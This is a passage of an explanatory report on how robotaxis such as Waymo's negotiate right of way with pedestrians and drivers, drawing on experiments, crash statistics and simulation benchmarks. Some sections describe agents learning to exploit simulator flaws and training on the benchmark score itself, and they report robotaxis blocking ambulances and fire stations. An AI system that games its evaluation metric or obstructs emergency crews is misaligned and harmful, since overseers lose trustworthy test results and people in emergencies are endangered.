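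Late in 2024, the Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler tested whether Waymo's cars give way. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how he would step onto a marked crosswalk in San Francisco, look at an approaching Waymo and wait to see if it stopped. In one week, more than a dozen drove past. Waymo explained that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross.

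It's impossible to calculate a failure rate without knowing how many Waymos stopped or how human drivers behaved at the same crosswalk. But the test does expose a weakness in the prediction, because someone who waits to check that the car is stopping looks a lot like someone who isn't going to cross. The cars would probably have stopped if Fowler had walked straight out, so in practice bold pedestrians get the priority that the law gives to all pedestrians.

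### Whether people really push in

The best evidence on the third step comes from *It's just another car driving*, in which Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed 52 residents of American cities where driverless cars operate. Ten described people taking advantage of the cars. One said it was easy to merge in front of a "robot car" because it would stop, and another had fun stepping off the kerb at the last second. A third rode slowly in a bicycle lane to see what a Cruise robotaxi would do, and it slowed until it stopped.

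More people reported caution, however. Nineteen said they were more careful around the cars, and 17 said they let the cars pass. The interviews were open-ended, so the counts reflect how many people mentioned a behavior, not how often they do it. Nordhoff and colleagues submitted the paper in April 2024, before Waymo made its cars more assertive.

Results from simulator studies are also mixed. In some of those that Nordhoff and colleagues review, pedestrians accepted shorter gaps in front of automated cars, while in others they waited longer or behaved no differently. Drivers pushed in more in several studies. In Broaddus and colleagues' simulator, described earlier, drivers went first more often against a car that always yielded than against a responsive one.

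There are also many anecdotes. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* describes a TikTok video in which a driver says she goes ahead of Waymos at stop signs when it's their turn. The article also quotes Austin residents who say Waymos run stop signs themselves. Stories like hers show that some people have drawn Millard-Ball's conclusion, but not how many.

The final step has the least evidence behind it. Robotaxis do hold up traffic at times. Small (2026) reports in *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* that they blocked intersections after San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, and that some people were stuck behind them for over three hours. But more than 100,000 people had gone to the waterfront, and a crowd that size would slow any driver. Millard-Ball also imagined a city in which most cars drive themselves. As long as human drivers share the street, a pedestrian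 who steps out without looking still risks stepping in front of one of them.

### Less guilt about exploiting a machine

People may also push in because they feel less bad about doing it to a machine. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) had people play one-off games for small sums of money, either with another person or with an AI agent. The AI agent cooperated at the same rate that people had with each other. In the chicken game, each player got 70 points if both gave way. If only one gave way, that player got 20 points and the other got 100. If neither gave way, both got nothing.

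The Trust game can represent a driver who has already stopped to let someone in. The first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. In the stag hunt, by contrast, a player who expects the other to cooperate earns most by cooperating too.

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
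|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person, but they cooperated less with the AI when they could gain by being selfish. In the stag hunt, where selfishness brought no gain, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. That counts against the idea that people simply wanted to beat a machine.

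In another game, the other player first took a risk purely as a kindness, and the participant could then share the reward or keep it all. Participants shared with 43% of people and 22% of AI agents, and those who kept everything felt less guilty when the other player was an AI.

The evidence is strongest for the Trust game and weakest for chicken, which is more like an encounter in traffic. Karpus and colleagues used a one-sided test for chicken because they had predicted the direction of the effect. The result was significant, but would have narrowly missed significance in a two-sided test. They then repeated both games with a different description of the AI. The Trust result held among 422 people, even when half of them were told that the AI earned money for an institution. The effect was weaker among the 214 people who played chicken, which the researchers attributed partly to people being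 more cautious during the pandemic.

The effect isn't universal either. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, ran two of the games with 600 people in Japan. As second players in the Trust game, 66% cooperated with a person and 56% with an AI, a gap that could be due to chance. In the prisoner's dilemma the rates were almost identical. The difference from the American results was statistically clear only in the Trust game, and the Japanese participants didn't play the game of chicken. Still, a company probably shouldn't assume that a yielding policy will work in San Francisco because it works in Tokyo.

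These results point to a different cause from the one Millard-Ball proposes, so they don't confirm his argument. His pedestrians go first because they are sure the car will stop, whereas these players were no surer that the AI would cooperate than that a person would. Both causes could operate at once on a street. But a robotaxi often has a passenger, and Karpus and colleagues haven't tested whether people would still act selfishly if that hurt a particular person the machine was serving.

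### Waymo becomes "confidently assertive"

In June 2025 the local news site SFist summarised a San Francisco Chronicle report that Waymo's cars had started to drive more like people. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who had been documenting the cars, took a reporter on a ride and pointed out "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness". At crosswalks, for instance, the cars began to roll when a pedestrian had almost finished crossing. David Margines, a Waymo product manager, said assertive driving is more predictable because it matches what people expect from other drivers. He also said the company's data showed the change had made the cars safer, but SFist hadn't seen the data.

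Chris Ludwick, another product manager, told the Wall Street Journal that Waymo was trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports his reasoning that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that Waymo couldn't have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change. He gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane, which the cars now pass even if they have to cross a double yellow line.

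One regular passenger had avoided taking Waymos downtown after getting stuck behind a double-parked car for several minutes. She now takes them there happily, though they sometimes pass other cars closely enough to startle her. People outside the cars had more mixed feelings. One man said a Waymo caught him off guard at a crosswalk by accelerating as soon as he was past its front. His account fits the rolling starts that Riggs saw, and suggests that driving like a person makes a car more predictable only to people who have noticed the change.

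Some of the complaints are better documented than others. Two police officers in San Bruno watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and pulled it over. Bindley describes one leaving a four-way stop alongside the car next to it, without waiting its turn. A San Francisco resident heard from a friend about a rolling stop, in which a car slows at a stop sign without fully stopping. Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully. Fowler's test came months before these reports, so the 2025 change can't fully explain why Waymos drive past people at crosswalks.

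By 2026 people were complaining that self-driving cars were sometimes too assertive and sometimes not assertive enough. SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) summarised a CNN investigation that drew on official records, lawsuits and videos of hundreds of incidents. San Franciscans reported close calls with schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. But the cars also froze in large numbers during a power cut and got in the way of emergency crews. Waymo replied that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

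In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), two passengers described calm rides, while a cyclist said a Waymo would have hit him if he hadn't been alert. Fowler had similarly concluded that people are safer inside these cars than near them.

The injury figures don't show that assertive driving has made the streets more dangerous. In December 2025, Waymo claimed that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, and Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives the company's latest figure as 95%. But crash counts don't include a wheelchair user who gives up on crossing.

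A single setting for assertiveness can't satisfy both sets of complaints, because the cars need to yield more in some places and less in others. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan mentions a Waymo that tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock on a freeway. Ludwick wants a car to go round a delivery truck that is blocking its way, but going round a line of police cars is badly wrong. The software has to recognise what each obstruction means to tell the two apart, and an explicit model of norms could help most with this.

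### What firmness teaches

Suppose a commuter meets a robotaxi every morning at a crossing where the light is green for the car. If she waits, she loses 4 seconds. If she steps off the kerb and the car stops for her, she loses nothing. But the car may instead hold its turn, by slowing to a speed from which it can still stop while continuing to roll forward. She then steps back, loses the same 4 seconds and has an unpleasant moment, which she would have given up 3 seconds to avoid. (Three seconds is the value that best fitted the behaviour of Soni and Fox's pedestrians.)

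If the car holds with probability *p*, stepping out loses her 7*p* seconds on average. Waiting is better for her only if 7*p* is more than 4, so the car has to hold more than 57% of the time. The worse the consequence, the less often it has to happen:

| What she risks by stepping out | Seconds she would give up to avoid it | How often it must happen to deter her |
|---|---|---|
| A mildly unpleasant moment | 3 | 57% |
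| A very unpleasant moment | 100 | 4% |
| A collision | 1,000,000 | 4 times in a million |

The second row uses the value that Soni and Fox had programmed into their vehicle before they measured how people behaved. A car with that setting would calculate that holding its course 4% of the time was firm enough, but the commuter would walk out in front of it every morning. People would presumably fear a faster vehicle more than one moving at 0.2 metres a second, but the faster vehicle would also be more dangerous.

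She decides whether to step out based on what the car did on earlier mornings. Suppose her estimate of *p* is the number of times the car has held, plus one, divided by the number of meetings, plus two. On her first morning the estimate is 1/2, so she expects to lose 3.5 seconds by stepping out and 4 by waiting, and she steps out. If the car holds, her estimate rises to 2/3, and the next day she waits. But if the car gives way on each of the first eight mornings, her estimate falls to 1/10, and the car would then have to hold 12 times in a row to change her decision. Waymo's cars had been known for driving politely for years before 2025, so the company may have had to change a lot of people's expectations.

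Human drivers deter people so well without trying because even a minute chance that the driver isn't looking is enough, as the last row of the table shows. A company could copy this by having its cars fail to stop four times in a million, but the threat would keep working only if the cars carried it out, since someone would test it, as Soni and Fox's pedestrians did. If one person stepped out during each of Waymo's 1.53 million monthly rides in California, the cars would hit about six people a month. Many of them, such as small children, would never have understood the threat.

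A car can safely take its turn only while the other person is still out of its path, so anyone willing to keep walking will get to go first. No change to the car's software can fix this part of the problem Millard-Ball describes.

Firmness may work better on drivers. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports an online driving experiment in which people bullied an automated car out of its right of way. They did so significantly less often after the car's policy adapted to punish them for it. The scenario was simplified, and the researchers hadn't yet worked out how such punishment would fit with a real car's safety features.

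### Other ways to discourage pushing in

Creeping forward is the easiest remedy for a company to adopt because the company doesn't need anyone's permission. It makes most sense at a four-way stop when it is clearly the car's turn and the other person is also in a car. At a crosswalk, it would mainly intimidate people who have a right to be there, and a slow walker can look much like someone blocking the car on purpose.

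A robotaxi's cameras could also record people who abuse it, but a recording achieves little unless someone acts on it. In Denver, a man has been stopping Waymos by pulling in front of them, boxing them in with traffic cones and throwing eggs. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that his car's registration led to a company that supplies cars to Lyft drivers. Prosecutors brought no charges, because he hadn't damaged anything and they didn't believe he had committed a crime. Cutting in at a stop sign is at least a traffic offence, and the car can be traced by its number plate. To identify pedestrians, a company would have to use their faces, which seems out of proportion to a few lost seconds.

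Fines can deter people without putting anyone in danger. If the commuter would give up two hours to avoid a fine, she would do better to wait if she expected more than one fine for every 1,800 times she stepped out. Millard-Ball lists stricter enforcement against jaywalking as a possible response, and Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* adds that liability for crashes would then fall mainly on pedestrians. These changes would make walking riskier and more expensive so that robotaxis could go faster, which is hard to justify in a city centre where most people are on foot.

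Karpus and colleagues raise the possibility of passing machines off as people, but warn that people who couldn't tell the two apart might start to exploit other humans too. Today's robotaxis would also be hard to disguise, since 50 of the people Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed said they could recognise one by its sensors.

Changing the street takes longer, but it can settle who goes first without anyone having to be firm. Fowler suggests flashing lights at crosswalks, which would also help pedestrians deal with human drivers. Millard-Ball's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* describes more drastic options. Planners could remove crosswalks and put up fences to keep traffic moving, or give the busiest streets to pedestrians and have automated cars drop people off at the edge.

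## Testing coordination in simulation and on the road

A company that makes its cars more assertive needs to know how people will respond before it installs the new software in thousands of them. Developers can test it with replayed recordings, simulated people who react, and human volunteers. They can then test it in real traffic, first with a supervisor on board and then without one. Each step is closer to everyday driving than the last, but also slower, riskier and harder to repeat.

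Replay takes few resources and endangers nobody. It can show whether a car detects people, stays in its lane and stops in time for someone who can't react to it, but not whether that person would have given way. A replayed driver may also hit a car that stops where the original kept going, so Cornelisse and colleagues count at-fault collisions separately. This is a fairer measure of the car's driving, but it can hide bad coordination, because a car that brakes for no reason usually isn't at fault when someone hits it from behind.

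An even simpler test measures how far a predicted path is from the recorded one. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reports that this is still the dominant method, although it correlates poorly with how well a model performs in closed-loop simulation. For example, if half the people at a kerb cross and half wait, a forecast that they all stop in the middle of the road will never be more than a few metres out, even though hardly anyone stops there.

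### How realistic the simulated people are

Waymo runs a public benchmark for simulated road users, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. It works like this:

1. As Waymo's *Sim Agents* page explains, entrants receive a map and one second of recorded movement for everyone in a scene.
2. Their software continues the scene for eight seconds in 32 different ways, with up to 128 road users.
3. For features such as speed and distance from other road users, the scorer works out how much probability the 32 versions gave to what really happened.
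4. The scorer averages the logarithms of those probabilities, converts the result into a score between 0 and 1, and combines the features into one weighted total.

*ECoSim* (2026) lists nine scored features, and Waymo added traffic-light violations in the 2025 version of its benchmark. Suppose a recorded driver slowed to walking pace at a certain moment. If the simulated driver does the same in 24 of the 32 simulations of that scene, the speed at that moment scores 0.75, but if it does so in only two, the speed scores 0.06. Even a perfect simulation would score less than 1, because real people don't always do the same thing in the same situation.

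Waymo's *Challenges* page says there is no formal contest in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. Wizwand's results tracker, *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025*, lists SMART-R1 first, with the next four entries within 0.0012 of its score. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) gives scores for two simpler methods.

| Simulated road users | Overall | Movement | Interaction | Use of the road |
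|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps a constant velocity | 0.399 | 0.225 | 0.433 | 0.454 |
| TrafficBots V1.5, an earlier learned model | 0.699 | 0.430 | 0.711 | 0.836 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.786 | 0.494 | 0.811 | 0.920 |

The learned models are clearly much better than constant velocity, but the score has gaps. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) points out that the score covers only selected road users, mostly those with long enough recordings. The paper adds collision, off-road and rule-violation rates for all moving road users. Developers have also begun to train on the score itself, as in *RLFTSim* (2026). A high score is then weaker evidence of realism, since training may have improved little beyond what the formula measures. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, questions whether any single number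 can capture how human a policy's behaviour is.

The score also compares simulated people only with the people recorded around the original car. If that car waited and a woman crossed, the recording can't show whether she would have stepped back if the new car had crept forward instead. Drivers in Broaddus and colleagues' simulator treated yielding and unyielding cars differently, so a simulator that is accurate for one style of driving may be wrong for another.

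### Suiting the simulator instead of the street

Small errors in a simulator can matter a lot, because training teaches an agent whatever works there. Suppose a car can push into a gap or wait. Pushing in saves 4 seconds if the driver behind brakes, and the designers count it as a loss of 100 seconds if the driver doesn't. Pushing in is worthwhile only if more than about 96% of drivers brake.

If 95% of real drivers brake but 97% of simulated ones do, pushing in gains an average of 0.9 seconds in the simulator but loses 1.2 on the road. The agent will learn to push in, and its test results will look good. The error would barely lower the simulator's realism score. With the logarithmic scoring described above, the faulty simulator would average 0.815 on this choice, compared with 0.820 for one with the right figure.

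Testing the agent with simulated people it didn't train with helps for the same reason as cross-play. Cornelisse and colleagues tested the agent with copies of itself, replays of recorded humans, and cars that follow a fixed formula. An agent that does well with all three is less likely to be exploiting the quirks of one, but all three could share an error, such as braking too readily.

### Volunteers and supervisors

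Human volunteers can do things that no simulator's designer thought of, so they are the natural check on simulated people. But studies rarely have more than a few dozen volunteers, and the volunteers know that nobody will let them get hurt. This made some pedestrians in Soni and Fox's study bolder.

Unlike simulation, supervised driving involves real strangers and real consequences. But the supervisor prevents many of the failures that the test is meant to find, so the developer has to estimate what would have happened without a takeover. For example, a supervisor who waves a pedestrian across may fix a misunderstanding that the software caused. The OECD incident entry *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026) also describes injuries to test drivers from sudden braking.

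### Comparing a car with a careful driver

When a car crashes in a test, its developers want to know whether a good human driver would have avoided the crash. A *reference driver* is a model of such a driver. Waymo (2022) introduced one called NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced ReD, short for Reference Driver, which it developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON focuses on when a driver would react. ReD also models how the driver chooses between braking and swerving, and how that choice changes as the situation develops.

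Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe the underlying model. It repeats four steps:

1. **See:** the simulated driver judges another vehicle's movement from how quickly it grows in view, and misses changes too small for a person to notice.
2. **Predict:** the model generates many paths the other vehicle might take, favouring those that follow traffic norms, such as staying in lane. If the vehicle breaks a norm, the model relaxes that assumption.
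3. **Become surprised:** evidence that the current plan is a bad one builds up over time. The driver makes a completely new plan only when it reaches a threshold.
4. **Choose:** the driver compares a limited number of plans, weighing the risk of a collision against harsh braking, lost speed and leaving the lane. Moving a foot between pedals takes 0.2 seconds.

In one run, the car ahead braked suddenly. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive it, another 0.6 to abandon the old plan and 0.2 to reach the brake, for a total of 1.4 seconds.

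The second step is an explicit model of norms. Without it, the simulated driver would be too cautious, because any car in the next lane might swerve. But the norm model can also lead the driver to make a humanlike mistake. In a driving simulator at the University of Leeds, an oncoming car steered into each participant's lane. At one angle, most people crashed. The simulated driver crashed in 82% of its runs at that angle, partly because it predicted that the other car would return to its own lane. When the researchers let it evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52% of runs.

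An automated car could therefore do better than the reference driver in that scenario and still crash more than half the time. The comparison is a reasonable way to find out what a competent person could have done, but it doesn't show that the car is safe enough.

Schumann and colleagues fitted the model by hand to two kinds of emergency, then tested it on a third without changing the settings. They programmed the relevant norms separately for each scenario and assumed that the other vehicle wouldn't react to the driver. The model as tested can therefore show how well someone escapes another driver's mistake, but not how two people work out who goes first. Waymo says ReD could extend to such interactions.

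Waymo's existing collision-avoidance tests have a similar focus. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe them as conflicts that other road users start and that require urgent evasive action. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transportation technology centre, estimates that about 95% of automated cars' accidents and disengagements happen in situations that are routine for people. He was speaking before Waymo announced ReD, but his criticism applies here because a set of emergencies would miss most of those cases.

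A company also has an obvious conflict of interest when it helps to set the standard for judging its own cars. Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so academics can examine the model, but they would also need Waymo's test scenarios to check its results.

A comparison with a modelled driver also depends on the starting speed. After the Santa Monica crash, Waymo compared its car with a model of an attentive driver, which may have started at the same speed as the car. If so, the comparison does not account for the possibility that a careful person would have been driving more slowly outside a school.

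### How many miles it takes

Records from driverless service need no model of a human driver, but they need an enormous number of miles. If fatal crashes happen at random at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *m* miles is *e* to the power −*rm*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, that chance must be no more than 5%. This means that *rm* must be at least the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3:

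miles needed with no fatal crash = 3 / rate

Self-driving cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a fatal crash to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That rate is slightly better than the American average, which Zipper gives as roughly one death per 80 million miles. A single fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to 578 million.

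The same formula shows that laboratory studies can establish little about rare events. Kalantari and colleagues saw no collisions in 1,279 crossings, but even if the crossings were independent, the true collision rate could be as high as one in 430.

By January 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes, though they weren't directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said this was a higher death rate per mile than the average driver's. The difference could easily be due to chance, because a fleet with exactly the average rate would have at least two deaths over that distance 47% of the time.

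The comparison is also biased against Waymo. When two ordinary cars collide and someone dies, the national rate counts that one death against the miles driven by both cars. When one of the cars is a robotaxi, the full death is counted against the robotaxi fleet's miles. Waymo agrees that it can't yet draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that a clear comparison will require around 2 billion miles.

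All these calculations assume the software stays the same. Koopman suggests resetting the count after each major update. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo had driven over 220 million miles by the end of March, so the fleet drove roughly 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, one version would need about 16 months to cover 275 million miles, and Waymo would probably have replaced it by then.

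### The driverless record

Waymo's safety data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The evidence about injuries is much stronger than the evidence about deaths because injuries are much more common.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
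| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The first row represents about three crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. Chance can't explain a gap that large.

The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the places where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury benchmark because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the benchmark.

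The weighting makes it hard to compare cities. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Its rates in the two cities are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86, but the human benchmark is 2.7 times as high in San Francisco.

An independent study reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety read the reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They judged that 22% were definitely or possibly reportable. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human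 drivers.

That study involves a lot of judgement, and its mileage figures came from Waymo. No national rule requires companies to report their driverless mileage, so the researchers couldn't calculate rates for Waymo's rivals. They found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars. Rear-end crashes make up a large share of robotaxi crashes, partly because other kinds have become so rare.

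Critics dispute whether the human benchmark is fair. Liu told Zipper that Waymo's cars have mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35mph or less. Excluding freeways from the benchmark only partly corrects for this. Koopman pointed out that Waymo's cars carry no passengers for around half of their mileage in California, so there are fewer people on board to injure. But empty seats can't explain most of the improvement, because pedestrian injury crashes are down 93% and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

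The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it can show that replacing average driving with Waymo's would reduce injuries, but not that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. Missy Cummings of George Mason University says that remote assistants may also affect Waymo's crash rates. The rates therefore describe the cars and their human assistants together.

Raw counts can mislead in the other direction. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled, but that the rate per mile had fallen as the fleet grew.

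### What crash rates leave out

Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touches the Waymo. If a cyclist swerves around a robotaxi in a bike lane and another car hits the cyclist, that crash isn't included. A sudden stop counts only if someone runs into the stopped car, and a blocked junction doesn't count.

The June 2026 CNN investigation that SFist summarised covers some of what's missing. San Francisco officials said police often had to respond to stalled robotaxis. Waymo's operators also asked for welfare checks on passengers who hadn't got out, some of whom were drunk and asleep. Waymo said it had since cut the emergency calls it makes about passengers by more than half. These incidents take up officers' time without injuring anyone. Arizona legislators proposed a bill to make companies report near misses, but it didn't advance.

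Delays to emergency crews are more serious. Axios (2026) reported that a Waymo picking up a passenger near a mass shooting in Austin blocked an ambulance from reaching the scene. Askhoma's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* reports that San Francisco's fire chief told federal officials that Waymos were frequently blocking fire stations and that "their default is to freeze". A robotaxi's crash record would not include the death of a patient whose ambulance arrived late.

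Official data on these delays are thin. In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA said it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. It had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters. But the agency named no companies or specific incidents (Carrier Management, 2026). Machine Herald (2026) reported that TechCrunch had found six cases in which first responders had to intervene, and that nobody had disclosed the total. Without both that total and a count of how often robotaxis meet emergency vehicles, nobody can calculate a rate or tell whether it is improving.

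### Measuring safety and coordination together

It would be useful to count encounters with other road users as well as miles, because a car can drive a long way on empty roads without coordinating with anyone.

| What to measure | What to count | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | Injury crashes per million miles, including those the car contributed to without contact | Average drivers on the same roads, and a careful reference driver |
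| Near misses | Times someone had to brake hard or swerve, per 1,000 encounters | Human drivers at the same places |
| Giving way | How often the car yields when it must, and how long different groups of pedestrians wait | The law, and equal treatment |
| Misunderstandings | False starts, standoffs and people stepping back onto the kerb, per 1,000 encounters | Human drivers at the same places |
| Other people's time | Minutes lost, multiplied by the number of people held up | Human drivers making similar trips |
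| Emergency crews | Seconds of delay per meeting with an emergency vehicle | Drivers who pull over promptly |
| Outside help | Remote answers and physical rescues per 1,000 miles | The previous software version |

Companies should publish each of these figures separately for every major software version. In a single combined score, time saved for passengers could offset blocked ambulances. A car that waits for everyone might do well on injuries, but the table would also show the time it wastes.

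Most coordination failures are common enough to measure quickly. By the formula above, 3,000 encounters without a false start would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. Waymo's cars complete about 50,000 rides a day in California, so they could collect that many encounters in hours. An independent group should also film the same junctions before and after an update, to record events that are missing from the cars' own logs.

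## Checking the effects on traffic and on people's habits

An agent can handle every encounter well and still leave the group worse off. Suppose a robotaxi stops for 5 seconds to let a driver out of a side street, which saves that driver 20 seconds. If eight cars are waiting behind the robotaxi, they lose 40 seconds in total and the robotaxi loses 5, so the street as a whole loses 25. An agent can also help the group without gaining anything itself, as when a car leaves a long gap and spares the drivers behind it from braking.

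Other effects build up over time or across a fleet. People may change how they drive once machines do part of the driving, and thousands of cars with the same software can make the same mistake at once. Even a few agents can have large effects. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a small number of bots that behaved partly at random helped a whole network of people to coordinate.

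### How automatic steering ended turn-taking

Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, tested whether a safety feature can change how people treat each other. They recruited 300 people online and put them in pairs. Each person remotely drove a real 6.5-centimetre-long robot car, using the view from its camera. The two cars started at opposite ends of a one-lane road and drove towards each other. A driver could leave the road to let the other past, but this cut the car's speed by three-quarters. Each pair played ten rounds. A driver could earn up to $1.50 per round, but earned less the longer they took, and nothing if they took more than 30 seconds or the cars crashed.

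This is a game of chicken. The researchers' payoff table uses symbols, but it is easier to follow with invented numbers. Say a clear run is worth 10 points, swerving by hand costs 4, and a last-moment automatic swerve costs 3. Your payoffs are then:

| | The other driver goes straight | The other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| You go straight, both steering by hand | 0 | 10 |
| You go straight, both with automatic steering | 7 | 10 |
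| You swerve | 6 | 6 |

With automatic steering, going straight is better whatever the other driver does, because the cars will swerve by themselves.

Shirado and colleagues say this turns chicken into a prisoner's dilemma. The name fits only loosely, since two drivers who both go straight get 7 each, more than the 6 they would get by both swerving. But they lose the chance to take turns, which would give each driver 10 and 6 in alternate rounds, an average of 8.

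The researchers compared manual driving, automatic steering, automatic braking, and automatic steering and braking together. The automatic braking stopped the car once, then left the decision to the driver. Half the pairs could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

| Assistance | One driver gave way, no messages | Took turns, no messages | Took turns, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
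| None | 34.6% of rounds | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | Similar to braking alone | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking seems to have helped by slowing the cars down, which gave each driver time to see what the other was doing. With automatic steering, people drove faster and mostly left the swerving to the machine. They also sent messages only 15% of the time, compared with 42% for manual drivers, and many of their messages came too late because the cars had passed.

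The last row helps separate the effect of the payoffs from the effect of handing over control. With both systems on, the car braked first and then swerved slowly, so an automatic swerve reduced the driver's payoff more than a manual one. In the table above, the 7 would drop to, say, 5, and the game would be chicken again. Drivers went back to yielding, but they rarely took turns, even when they could send messages. The payoffs therefore explain the drop in yielding better than the loss of turn-taking. Shirado and colleagues suggest that people stop seeing the encounter as a shared problem once the car will prevent a crash anyway.

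In this experiment, automatic steering reduced crashes, which ended 10.7% of the manual rounds without messages, and drivers who had it finished about 2.5 seconds sooner than manual drivers. They also earned more than any other group, including the pairs who took turns, so an automatic swerve must have reduced their earnings less than it does in the invented numbers. Shirado and colleagues describe the lower earnings of manual drivers as a 14.7% surcharge for the chance to reciprocate. "Surcharge" is a poor description, because they assigned people to manual driving at random and nobody chose to pay. Still, drivers were happier with a partner who gave way, however much they earned, so earnings don't measure everything they cared about.

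In a further test with 30 pairs, the researchers switched automatic steering on or off after the fifth round and told both drivers. Drivers quickly stopped giving way when it came on, but they didn't give way significantly more often after it went off. The researchers take this as a sign that the effect lasts, but the evidence is weak. Only 15 pairs had the steering switched off, and they then played five rounds of at most 30 seconds each. These pairs had also started the game with automatic steering, so they had never built up a habit of taking turns. The result may show that such habits are slow to form rather than slow to recover.

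### From assisted drivers to driverless cars

Both drivers in the experiment were people. A robotaxi has no driver who could become more selfish, but the people around it can still change. A car that always stops removes the 0 from the other driver's side of the table, just as automatic steering did, which fits the reports of drivers cutting in on robotaxis. But the change is one-sided, because the robotaxi's passenger does all the waiting.

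People may find it harder to establish turn-taking with a robotaxi than with a neighbour, because they may feel less guilty about exploiting a machine, as some of Karpus and colleagues' players did. The pairs in the robot-car game also met ten times in a row, while most road users never knowingly meet twice. A fleet is an exception, because a commuter who meets different Waymos every morning is in effect dealing with the same driver.

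More worryingly, people who get used to pushing in front of machines might start doing it to each other. The robot-car experiment can't test this, since nobody in it met a machine and then a person. A city could find out by filming the same merges before and after robotaxis arrive and counting how often human drivers let each other in. It would also need to film a similar city without robotaxis, because driving habits can change for other reasons.

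The result for automatic braking is more encouraging for designers. A driverless car does something similar when it slows early and leaves the other person time to decide.

### One steady car can calm a line of traffic

Heavy traffic can stop and start even when nothing is blocking the road. One driver slows a little, the next brakes slightly harder to keep a safe distance, and the effect grows until cars further back have to stop. The stoppage then moves backwards through the traffic as a wave. This wastes fuel and time, even though each driver is reacting sensibly to the car in front.

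Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, reproduced stop-and-go waves with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circular track. They told the drivers to close any gap that opened up, and waves soon appeared. One car then began holding the traffic's average speed, slowing only when safety required it.

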